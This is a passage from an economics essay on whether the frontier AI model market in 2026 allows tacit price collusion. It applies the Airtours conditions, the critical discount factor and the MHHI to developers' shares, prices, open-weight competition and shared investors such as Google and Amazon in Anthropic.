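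Large buyers can make collusion harder by buying through large, infrequent contracts, which raise the reward for undercutting and delay any retaliation until the next contract. The US government bought vaccines in bulk partly for this reason, according to Ivaldi and colleagues. A strong buyer may also be able to resist high prices even from a monopolist, which leaves colluding firms with less to gain.

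Rivals can also show restraint on matters other than price without an agreement, though some matters are harder to coordinate on than others. Stigler pointed out that firms need a common policy they can all recognise as the best one. He thought the best policy was fairly clear for favourable legislation and very unclear for the direction of research. Ivaldi and colleagues call collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because firms cannot easily see what their rivals are working on, projects are uncertain and results arrive late. A rival's slow progress may be due to restraint or failure, and a secret programme may have succeeded by the time others discover it. Rivals would therefore find it hard to slow research together by tacit understanding alone.

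### The three conditions in the Airtours case

In September 1999 the European Commission blocked Airtours, a British package-holiday company, from buying its rival First Choice. By the Commission's figures, Thomson had 27 per cent of the British market for short-haul foreign package holidays, Airtours 21, Thomas Cook 20 and First Choice 11. The merger would have left three large companies with about 80 per cent between them and raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 462 points, to about 2,170. The Commission argued that the remaining three would start offering fewer holidays, though it did not claim that the four were already holding back. It argued that each company would be afraid to offer more because the others could respond by flooding the market.

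Airtours challenged the decision. The Court of First Instance's judgment in *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002) lists three conditions for this kind of tacit coordination. Both sides accepted the conditions, and they are still a useful summary of the theory.

1. Each company must be able to see, precisely and quickly enough, whether the others are keeping to the common policy. This is the problem of delay and secret discounts.
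2. Coordination must last, which requires a credible threat of retaliation. Each company must expect a bid for a larger market share to provoke the same from its rivals and so bring no benefit. The critical discount factor expresses this condition in numbers.
3. Competitors outside the group, including companies that have not yet entered the market, and customers must not be able to undo the results. Entry barriers and the strength of buyers belong here.

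All three conditions must hold, and the court required the Commission to produce convincing evidence of them. The court annulled the ban and, according to Agence Europe's *Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* (2002), found that none of the three was met. High concentration was not enough, even though the merger would have left only three large companies.

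### Why favourable conditions do not prove collusion

A market can meet every condition in the theory and still be fiercely competitive. In the basic model, if every firm expects the others always to price at cost, no firm can earn more by charging a different price, however patient they all are. Competition is therefore always a possible equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that no firm gains by abandoning alone. When the discount factor is high enough, the monopoly price and every price between it and cost are also possible equilibria, and the theory doesn't predict which one will occur.

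To move from competition to collusion, firms must come to share the same expectations, and they may never do so without talking. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that this is harder when there are many firms or when their products differ. A clothing shop, for example, may not know whether its rivals would regard a Christmas promotion as a breach of their unspoken understanding. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that theory alone cannot establish whether firms are colluding and that investigators must look at how the industry has behaved. For mergers, they recommend the more modest question of whether collusion would become easier.

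Collusion is easier to rule out than to establish. If rivals cannot see one another's prices, or if any of them may be gone within months, each has a strong incentive to cheat whatever it expects of the others. But the inputs to the formula are estimates, and outsiders cannot observe a firm's discount factor, which is how much it values future profits relative to present ones.

Evidence from actual markets is fairly limited. Stigler compared 17 American industries and found that profits were unrelated to concentration unless the Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeded 2,500 or the four largest firms had more than about 80 per cent of output. He thought his results favoured the theory but did not strongly support it. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, studied the merger cases in which the European Commission had expected coordination. The Commission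 treated tacit collusion as rare and found it mostly in markets with two firms of similar size. These cases show what officials believed, and they would not include tacit collusion that nobody noticed.

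## Whether the market for frontier models allows such restraint

The European Commission found tacit collusion mostly in markets with two firms of similar size, and by one measure the American market for frontier models was close to such a market in late 2026. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, publishes data on its customers' AI spending. In the week to 15 November, Anthropic received 58.7 per cent of their spending on AI usage and OpenAI 37.2 per cent, according to the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie*. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,830, far above 2,500, the level at which Stigler began to see higher profits.

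The two companies' revenues are split in nearly the same way. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of it from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion, about 63 per cent of the combined total.

But Ramp's customers include many technology and fast-growing companies, so they don't represent the whole economy. Its adoption index counts any company that pays for an AI product (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), and it probably misses AI bundled with other software, which matters for Google. It also leaves out consumers, and OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of developers gives a very different impression. According to the OECD, 47 developers offered language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. For business customers in the United States, the spending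 data are probably the better guide.

These shares have not been stable. Korinek and Vipra's figures give OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, a combined 69 per cent of the market for generative AI at the end of 2023. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that the proportion of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.6 to 44.8 per cent in the year to October 2026, while the proportion paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6 per cent. Companies that were holding back would be unlikely to let one of them nearly triple its customer base in a year. But OpenAI did not lose customers, because many companies pay for both.

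### Entry, exit and the open-weight fringe

New suppliers can still reach the frontier if they have enough money. xAI had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding in 2023. In October 2026, 6.3 per cent of Ramp's customers paid its successor, SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, expects a three-way race that will push down OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Entry is quicker for specialised products. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, TypeSafe AI's Jev, a model that uses few tokens and suits particular business tasks, gained one percentage point of Ramp's customers within a month.

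Some developers have stopped competing at the frontier. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training was an important reason. Mistral, the best-known French developer, sells to fewer than 1 per cent of Ramp's customers.

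The main outside pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Economists would call their suppliers a competitive fringe, meaning smaller sellers that take customers when the leading companies charge too much. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that these followers will stay close to the leaders. A model's abilities improve slowly as its developer adds computing power, so a model nearly as good as the best costs far less to train. Better methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability every eight months, according to an estimate the paper cites from the research group Epoch AI. Its main example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4 after a training run that cost about $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Critics point out that the $5 million excludes the research that made the run possible.

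Goldstein and Salib estimate that the followers are about six months behind the leading developers. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the gap between leading closed American models and open-weight ones had narrowed to just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If that is right, the leading developers could charge a collusive price only for work that even the best models could not do about four months earlier.

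Open-weight models can have this effect without a large share of spending. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) points out that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Open-weight models are less of a threat for the hardest work, which also accounts for most of the spending. In October, 69.5 per cent of spending went to the leading developers' strongest models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra), and engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer-service teams, which can often manage with cheaper models, had increased their share from 0.8 to 13.3 per cent since June.

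### What happened to prices in 2026

Developers charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word, and charge more for text the model writes than for text the customer sends. The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. The summer prices come from Woolf's timeline and the September prices from news reports, including Singh (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI roll out cheaper models amid intensifying AI race*.

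| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| 26 June | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 |
| 30 June | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 |
| 24 July | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| September | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| September | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
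| 22 September | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The input price of the Luna line fell by 90 per cent in under three months, continuing a longer trend. OpenAI's o3 launched at $10 per million input tokens, and its more capable successor, GPT-5, launched at $1.25 in August 2025. The OECD found that prices fell sharply in every part of the market, including coding.

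Prices did not fall at the top of the range. Astra's input price was double that of GPT-5.6 Sol and identical to Fable 5.1's, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (凤凰网, 2026). The leading developers could be avoiding price competition at the frontier while competing on price below it. But Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work at 40 per cent of the token price, so few customers need to pay the top price for long.

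Falling token prices may also overstate how much cheaper AI has become. The OECD warns that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, use so many more tokens per task that the effective cost of using AI may rise. Anthropic, however, calculated that typical work would cost about 40 per cent less with Opus 5.5, although its token prices fell by only 20 per cent, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâda fiyat yarışı kızıştı*. The price of re-reading stored text fell from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens, and the model needs fewer tokens to do the same job. Both claims can be true, because a given task can get cheaper while customers hand over longer tasks.

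Differences in how many tokens models use complicate collusion on price. If two developers kept the same price per token, either could still undercut the other by making its model finish a task in fewer tokens, and the other could not easily tell deliberate cheating from good engineering.

### How quickly rivals learn of a price cut and respond

Developers publish their list prices, so rivals can see a cut the same day. They also respond quickly. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released their cheaper September models within hours of each other. The companies had probably prepared both releases in advance, so the timing may reflect competition for attention more than competition on price. Still, a developer that lowers its list price can expect rivals to respond within weeks, which favours restraint.

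Private discounts are harder to see than list prices, and they matter a great deal because about 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. Stigler expected secret price-cutting to concentrate on such large buyers. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, businesses that have signed or seen contracts with the two developers say that customers have the stronger bargaining position and that the developers will discount from the list price, but nobody has published the contracts.

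Ramp's data make discounts somewhat less secret. A developer that lost large customers to a hidden discount might see its rival's share of spending jump a few weeks later. The data would then help developers detect cheating, as a trade association's figures can, although Ramp compiles them for other purposes and covers only its own customers.

Customers can also switch suppliers easily. The share of enterprises running three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 per cent, according to a chart in Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026). In August 2026 Ramp and the payment company Stripe both introduced services that send each task to whichever model gives the best results, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe and Ramp Are Betting on AI Traffic Controllers* (2026). A customer using such a service can change suppliers without changing its software, so a small price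 cut can win a lot of business at once. This makes cheating more tempting, but the developer could lose that business just as fast when a rival responded.

Switching suppliers may not stay this easy. The OECD warns that as companies build agents into their computer systems, security concerns could make switching more expensive and favour companies that sell AI and security together. Individual subscribers already switch less readily. Korinek and Vipra note that a flat monthly fee discourages people from paying several providers, which protects whichever one they chose first.

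### Growth, costs and computing capacity

Growth favours collusion, but it slowed abruptly in the second half of 2026, according to Ramp's figures. Spending on tokens rose by 42 per cent in July but only 1.5 per cent across August and September. In October AI spending rose by 1.65 per cent, while the average price per token fell by 21 per cent in about a month. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said that "Jevons paradox broke", referring to the idea that when something becomes cheaper, people use so much more of it that total spending rises. OpenAI still told investors that its revenue would triple to $105 billion in 2027, though it was trying to raise money from them at the time.

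If cutting token prices no longer raises revenue much, each round of cuts leaves the developers as a group worse off than they expected, so they have more to gain from stopping together. But each could still win customers from the others if it alone cut prices. Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's tokens fell by 13 per cent in September, so the developers have presumably noticed the problem.

Differences in cost make it harder for the developers to settle on one price. No developer publishes its cost of serving a token, but their positions clearly differ. Google designs its own AI chips, which Korinek and Vipra describe as particularly efficient for training. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including staff share awards, while Anthropic's was $567 million. Goldstein and Salib attribute the developers' losses mainly to spending on research and growth,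 so OpenAI's loss does not prove that it sells below cost. But the loss makes its future profit less certain, and a company that urgently needs new customers or investors may care more about this quarter's sales than about the risk of a price war next year.

These losses are also weak evidence against successful collusion, because a cartel that had raised prices far above cost would normally earn large profits.

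The effect of computing capacity on collusion is harder to judge. Korinek and Vipra expected access to chips to remain a bottleneck. A shortage that affected every developer equally would have no clear effect on collusion, but capacity is unequal, which makes collusion harder. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI with an "immense compute advantage", and a large entrant with spare capacity and few existing customers has a strong incentive to cut prices. The five largest American technology companies planned to increase capital spending from $400 billion in 2025 to $660 billion in 2026, which should ease the shortage, although not equally for every developer.

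### Contact in other markets

Alphabet competes with other technology companies in search, cloud computing, chips and AI models. The three largest cloud providers had 74 per cent of the cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors. Because these markets are concentrated, a company that cut its AI prices could be hurt by retaliation in them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have much less to threaten each other with, because both earn most of their money from AI models. This may be changing, since in November 2026 Anthropic launched applications that compete with Google's and Microsoft's, so it now faces both companies in more markets. Google sells cloud services to Anthropic and owns part of it, so Google may have less interest than an ordinary rival in seeing Anthropic's prices fall.

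### Similar terms and open hostility

Some of the developers' prices and terms look suspiciously alike. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $20 a month for a basic paid subscription and $200 for their most expensive individual plan, and Google charged $19.99 for its basic plan. OpenAI and Anthropic both set five-hour and weekly limits on subscribers' use of their coding tools. All three companies' terms of service forbade customers to use the models' output to develop competing models.

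Each of these practices has an innocent explanation. A later entrant often copies the price that customers already know, usage limits are an obvious response to a shortage of chips, and a developer would want to stop rivals from training on its output whatever other developers did. But the ban on building competing models deserves more attention than the subscription prices, because it could slow the followers whose cheap models keep prices down. A developer that dropped the ban might attract customers who want to train their own models, but so far the leading companies have had no visible reason to try.

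The developers otherwise seem to have little goodwill toward one another. In August 2025 Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas, alleging that Apple's agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone, together with its treatment of other chatbots in the App Store, unlawfully shut out competitors. OpenAI and Apple rejected the claims, and the judge refused to dismiss the case at an early stage. The companies' willingness to use antitrust law against one another would be a serious obstacle to any secret agreement. The arrangement described in the suit could also be a barrier to entry, because a chatbot that comes with the phone may keep its users even if another one is better or cheaper. The OECD lists such default positions among the risks to competition.

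Developers compete for staff as well. Korinek and Vipra observe that entrants often have to hire people away from the leaders and pay extra to do so. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers like that would have broken any understanding between the companies not to bid for one another's researchers.

The developers also attack each other in public. In February 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced plans to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran advertisements around the Super Bowl that mocked advertising in chatbots. Altman called the campaign dishonest. Tacit collusion requires companies to trust each other to behave predictably, even if they dislike each other, and lawsuits and insults do not help build that trust.

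### Whether the market will settle on a few sellers

Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024 that competition was fierce, but they doubted it would last. They compared AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies entered and lost money for years before only one or a few survived. Spending on computing power for the largest models had roughly tripled every year. If the cost of training rises faster than the market grows, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. They thought it was unclear which would grow faster.

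They also described a feedback loop in AI research. A developer with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster, and may keep extending its lead unless further progress becomes much harder.

Goldstein and Salib think this outlook is too gloomy. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two, usually because setting up costs a lot and each extra sale costs little. They argue that whether high fixed costs create a natural monopoly depends on the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, but OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base gives a developer a lasting advantage, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and user data matters little for that. Korinek and Vipra had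 already conceded that user data was not the main source of improvement, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

Customers' tastes also differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's and will pay for both, which makes it harder for one company to take the whole market.

The disagreement depends on whether other developers stay close to the leader. If they remain four to six months behind, Goldstein and Salib are probably right that a leader cannot charge high prices for long. If the leader's internal models speed up its research, the gap could widen quickly, and past figures on the cost of catching up would be a poor guide. Goldstein and Salib also deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where the OECD sees the strongest concentration. An open-weight developer that cannot get enough chips, or can get them only through a rival's cloud, is a weaker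 competitor than it appears from its published models.

Goldstein and Salib's conclusion would not rule out collusion even if it were entirely correct. Tacit collusion needs at least two companies that expect to survive, so a market that settles at two or four developers would suit it better than one heading for a single winner. Goldstein and Salib accept that the frontier developers may form an oligopoly with unusually high profits, and think this could be a good outcome because the profits would pay for innovation and competitors catching up would soon erode them.

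### Price collusion, condition by condition

The evidence to the end of 2026 is more mixed than either the price war or the concentration of spending suggests.

| Condition | State of the market at the end of 2026 | Effect on price collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Two companies take nearly all of Ramp's measured spending, with a third growing | Easier |
| Visibility of prices | Public list prices, but private discounts for the largest customers | Easier for small buyers, harder for large ones |
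| Speed of response | Hours to weeks for list prices | Easier |
| Entry and outside competition | Open-weight models about four months behind | Much harder |
| Turnover of the lead | Models stay at the frontier for a few months | Harder |
| Growth | Slowed sharply on Ramp in late 2026 | Slightly harder, though price cuts also bring in less |
| Costs and capacity | Unequal and mostly secret | Harder |
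| Switching | Easy for businesses, less so for individuals | Unclear |
| Contact in other markets | Extensive for Alphabet, slight between OpenAI and Anthropic | Little effect so far |

Price collusion looks hard, mainly because developers face outside competitors and no lead lasts long. The first two Airtours conditions are at least partly met, since the leading developers can watch one another's list prices and retaliate quickly. The third condition, that outsiders cannot undo the arrangement, is clearly not met. Restraint is most plausible on the very best models, for which open-weight models are not yet a substitute and the two leading list prices already match.

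A slower market could change this. Suppose a developer that loses its place at the frontier loses all its customers, the market is not growing and interest is 1 per cent a month. The formula for the critical discount factor then gives the largest number of equal companies for which collusion would be profitable.

| Average time at the frontier | Rivals respond after one month | Rivals respond after three months |
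|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 companies | None |
| 6 months | 5 companies | 2 companies |
| 12 months | 10 companies | 3 companies |

If a developer stays at the frontier for four months, collusion is profitable only for a small group that responds quickly. If it stays for twelve months, even three companies that take three months to discover a secret discount would do better by keeping prices up. The table probably makes collusion look harder than it is, because a developer that falls behind does not lose all its customers. OpenAI kept the same share of Ramp's customers for a year while Anthropic overtook it. On the other hand, the formula leaves out open-weight models.

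A joint slowdown by the leading American developers would move them towards the bottom row of the table, but it would also give the open-weight developers time to catch up, which would push prices down. A slowdown would favour collusion if it also bound the outsiders or came with restrictions on open-weight models. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models by July 2026. Their concern may be sincere, but those models are also the main constraint on the two companies' prices.

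## Shared investors, suppliers and board ties

The theory of tacit collusion assumes that each company cares only about its own profit. That assumption is doubtful under common ownership, where the same investors hold stakes in several competing companies. Suppose an investor owns 10 per cent of each of four AI developers, and one of them cuts its price to take customers from another. An investor who owned shares only in the price-cutter would be pleased. The investor with four stakes gains on one what it loses on another, and the lower price reduces the four developers' combined profit.

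Some frontier developers have closer ties than this. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents computers to it and sells its models, but also competes with it.

### How shared owners could soften competition

Shareholders elect directors, and directors choose the chief executive. An investor with stakes in all four companies could vote against directors who wanted a price war. But at most frontier developers, the founders or a foundation can outvote all other shareholders.

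Managers' pay can also weaken competition. A chief executive whose pay rises whenever the whole industry does well gains little by taking customers from rivals. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, found that managers' wealth depended less on their own company's performance where rivals had more owners in common. This effect seems weak among the AI developers so far. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, together own about 10 per cent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), so they gain a great deal by beating rivals.

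An investor could also carry information between companies. Someone who has seen two developers' plans may steer each away from the other's best customers without sharing any documents. OpenAI has tried to limit this risk. In testimony in Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman denied that OpenAI forbade its investors to back rivals, but said that investors with continuing access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

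Through the last route, shared investors can weaken competition without doing anything. Fighting for market share is hard work, and some managers will avoid it unless their owners insist. An investor with stakes in four competitors has less reason to insist than one with a stake in only one of them. Since this leaves no letters or votes as evidence, researchers have to look for its effects in prices.

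### Measuring common ownership

Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, adapted the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to take account of shared owners. They assumed that managers try to maximise what their shareholders earn from all their investments together, and that shareholders with more control count for more. The result is the modified HHI, or MHHI:

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ ÷ Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

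- j and k each run through every company in the market, and i runs through every investor.
- sⱼ and sₖ are the companies' market shares in per cent.
- βᵢₖ is the fraction of company k's profit that belongs to investor i, and βᵢⱼ is the same for company j.
- γᵢⱼ is investor i's fraction of the control over company j.

The expression in brackets is the weight that company j's managers put on a dollar of company k's profit, compared with a dollar of their own company's profit. When j and k are the same company, the weight is 1 and the term is a squared market share. Those terms add up to the ordinary index, and the remaining terms measure the effect of common ownership.

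Take four companies with 25 per cent of the market each, and one investor with 10 per cent of every company. Each company also has a separate shareholder with 30 per cent, who owns nothing in the other three, and all other owners are too small to matter. The usual assumption is that control is proportional to ownership, so γ equals β. The weight each company puts on a rival's profit is then

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1

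Counting each direction separately, there are 12 pairs of companies, and each adds 25 × 25 × 0.1 = 62.5 points. Together they add 750 to the ordinary index of 2,500, for an MHHI of 3,250.

If tiny shareholders replace the separate 30 per cent holders and own the other 90 per cent of each company, the weight becomes 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1, each pair adds 625 points, and the MHHI is 10,000, the score of a monopoly. The common investor still owns only a tenth of each company. But the formula now counts it as the only shareholder whose interests matter, and it would like the four companies to act as one.

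This jump comes entirely from an assumption about control that nobody can check directly. If the other 90 per cent belonged to 90 people with 1 per cent each, which would look much the same from outside, the weight would fall to about 0.53 and the MHHI to about 6,450. If the separate 30 per cent holders had complete control of their companies, the weight would be zero and the MHHI would return to 2,500.

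The differences matter for prices. In the model behind the MHHI, companies choose how much to sell. Their average profit margin equals the MHHI divided by 10,000 times the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, the margin is 12.5 per cent of the price at an MHHI of 2,500, about 16 per cent at 3,250 and 50 per cent at 10,000. The model may suit AI badly, since developers set prices and sell as much as customers want. The weights on rivals' profits would still matter, but the margin could not be calculated directly from the MHHI.

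### The airline evidence and the dispute about it

The best-known test of the theory concerns American air fares. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, 2018) studied domestic routes from 2001 to 2014. Airlines suit this test because each route is a separate market. The same fund managers own shares in most large airlines, but different airlines serve different routes, so the amount of common ownership varies from route to route and over time.

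Azar, Schmalz and Tecu studied whether an airline's fares on a route rose with common ownership, and estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which combined the two firms' airline shares for reasons unrelated to any particular route. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase should have increased common ownership most.

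Other economists have disputed the result. The MHHI combines ownership with market shares, and market shares change with costs and demand, which also affect fares. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) separated the two parts and attributed the correlation to market shares. It also found that the results depended on who is assumed to control an airline during bankruptcy, which several large carriers went through in those years. O'Brien, one of the two economists who devised the MHHI, also co-wrote *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues, 2017), which estimated how fares responded to the weights on rivals' profits instead of to the MHHI and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

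Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied that the critics had not removed the correlation, and that the BlackRock test answered the objection about market shares because it relied on a change in ownership alone. This is reasonable, but BlackRock's purchase happened during a financial crisis. Lewellen and Lowry (2021), in *Does Common Ownership Really Increase Firm Coordination?*, argued that the crisis probably caused the effects that earlier studies had attributed to mergers of fund managers in those years.

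The airline evidence is therefore too contested to support a confident claim about other industries. It would also apply poorly to AI, because fund managers were among the largest shareholders of most airlines and no founder could outvote them.

### Who owns what at the end of 2026

Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives the clearest view of any developer's investors. Amazon was to own 14.7 per cent and Google 13.7 per cent after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $159 billion and $147 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

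Besides its shares in Anthropic, Amazon holds convertible notes, which are loans that it can exchange for shares. It would own 23.8 per cent if it converted them all, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership, so it kept some of the notes as debt. The October version of the filing put that cap at 12 per cent, and press accounts do not explain how this fits with Amazon's 14.7 per cent shareholding. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, recommends treating such notes as already converted. That is sensible when considering Amazon's incentives, since it profits from a rise in Anthropic's value whether or not it converts the notes.

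Google and Amazon have almost no say in how Anthropic is run. They hold Class N shares, which receive the same profits as ordinary shares but carry no votes except where the law requires them. The shares gain votes only when Google or Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Amazon has no director or observer on the board.

Several suppliers bought shares alongside the public. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC together bought $26 billion of Class N shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each. The other five bought the remaining $6 billion.

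Three of these investors have also backed OpenAI. Microsoft held 27 per cent of the company in October 2025, though later funding rounds have probably reduced its share. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion, most of it subject to conditions, and that Nvidia would invest $30 billion. Nvidia also joined a funding round for xAI in January 2026, just before SpaceX bought the company. In late 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia had planned to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic after Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*.

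Venture capital firms also hold stakes in several developers. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, by the blogger tmychow, lists Sequoia Capital as an investor in OpenAI, xAI and several smaller laboratories, and Andreessen Horowitz as an investor in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, Sequoia put $3 billion into Anthropic in 2026, which gives it a stake in three of the leading American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company that backed both OpenAI and xAI, joined Anthropic's May funding round (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these holdings are small. Anthropic's prospectus names only Amazon and Alphabet as significant holders, because it does not have to identify owners of less than 5 per cent who are not selling.

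The table separates the kinds of tie where the terms are public. The figures for minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceXAI figure comes from *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times).

| Companies | Equity | Votes and board seats | Revenue from selling models | Computing |
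|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | OpenAI's foundation appoints every director | Microsoft keeps all the revenue when it sells OpenAI's models on its cloud | OpenAI committed a further $250bn in October 2025 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7%, or 23.8% with all notes converted | No votes, director or observer | Amazon sells Claude for a fee | Anthropic owes at least $110.0bn |
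| Google and Anthropic | 13.7% | No votes | Google sells Claude for a fee | Anthropic owes at least $121.3bn |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Under 5% | No votes on the shares bought at the listing | Microsoft sells Claude for a fee | Anthropic owes at least $44.9bn |
| SpaceXAI and Anthropic | None reported | None reported | None reported | Anthropic may pay up to $120.5bn |

### When one developer owns part of another

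The MHHI is reassuring about outside investors in these companies. If the people who control SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic own little in rival developers, their companies put almost no weight on rivals' profits, whatever Sequoia or an index fund would prefer.

Google's stake in Anthropic is different because Google is also a competitor. Founder control offers no protection here, since no matter who runs Alphabet, the company gets 13.7 cents of each dollar Anthropic makes for its shareholders and loses that share when Anthropic loses the dollar to Gemini.

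O'Brien and Salop calculate that if a company owns a fraction β of a rival but has no influence over it, the stake adds β times the product of their market shares to the modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. If Google and the rival it partly owns each had 25 per cent of the market, Google's 13.7 per cent stake would add 25 × 25 × 0.137, or about 86 points. A full merger would add 1,250.

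If the same 13.7 per cent instead came with complete control of Anthropic, the addition would be the product of the market shares times (β + 1/β), or about 4,650 points, far more than a merger would add. Google would bear only 13.7 per cent of any loss to Anthropic, so it would run the company as if a dollar of its own profit were worth $7.30 of Anthropic's. The rule that Class N shares carry no votes therefore matters more to competition than the size of the stakes.

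Google and Amazon could still gain influence by setting conditions on their money. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches a milestone in computing capacity. The published contracts omit the targets. But these conditions reward Anthropic for growing, which is the opposite of what an investor trying to restrain a rival would want.

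### Fees and what resellers can see

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, collect the payment, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that the fees came to about 16 cents on each dollar in 2025.

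Google's fees for selling Claude through its cloud may reduce its incentive to compete with Anthropic more than its shares in the company do. Suppose a Google cloud customer will spend $100 on either Gemini or Claude, and that either model leaves $40 after running costs (an invented figure). If the customer chooses Gemini, Google earns $40. If the customer chooses Claude, Google keeps a $16 fee, and its 13.7 per cent share of Anthropic's remaining $24 is worth about $3. Google therefore gains only about $21 by winning the customer. If the customer would otherwise buy directly from Anthropic, Google gains about $35, because it would receive no fee from the direct sale.

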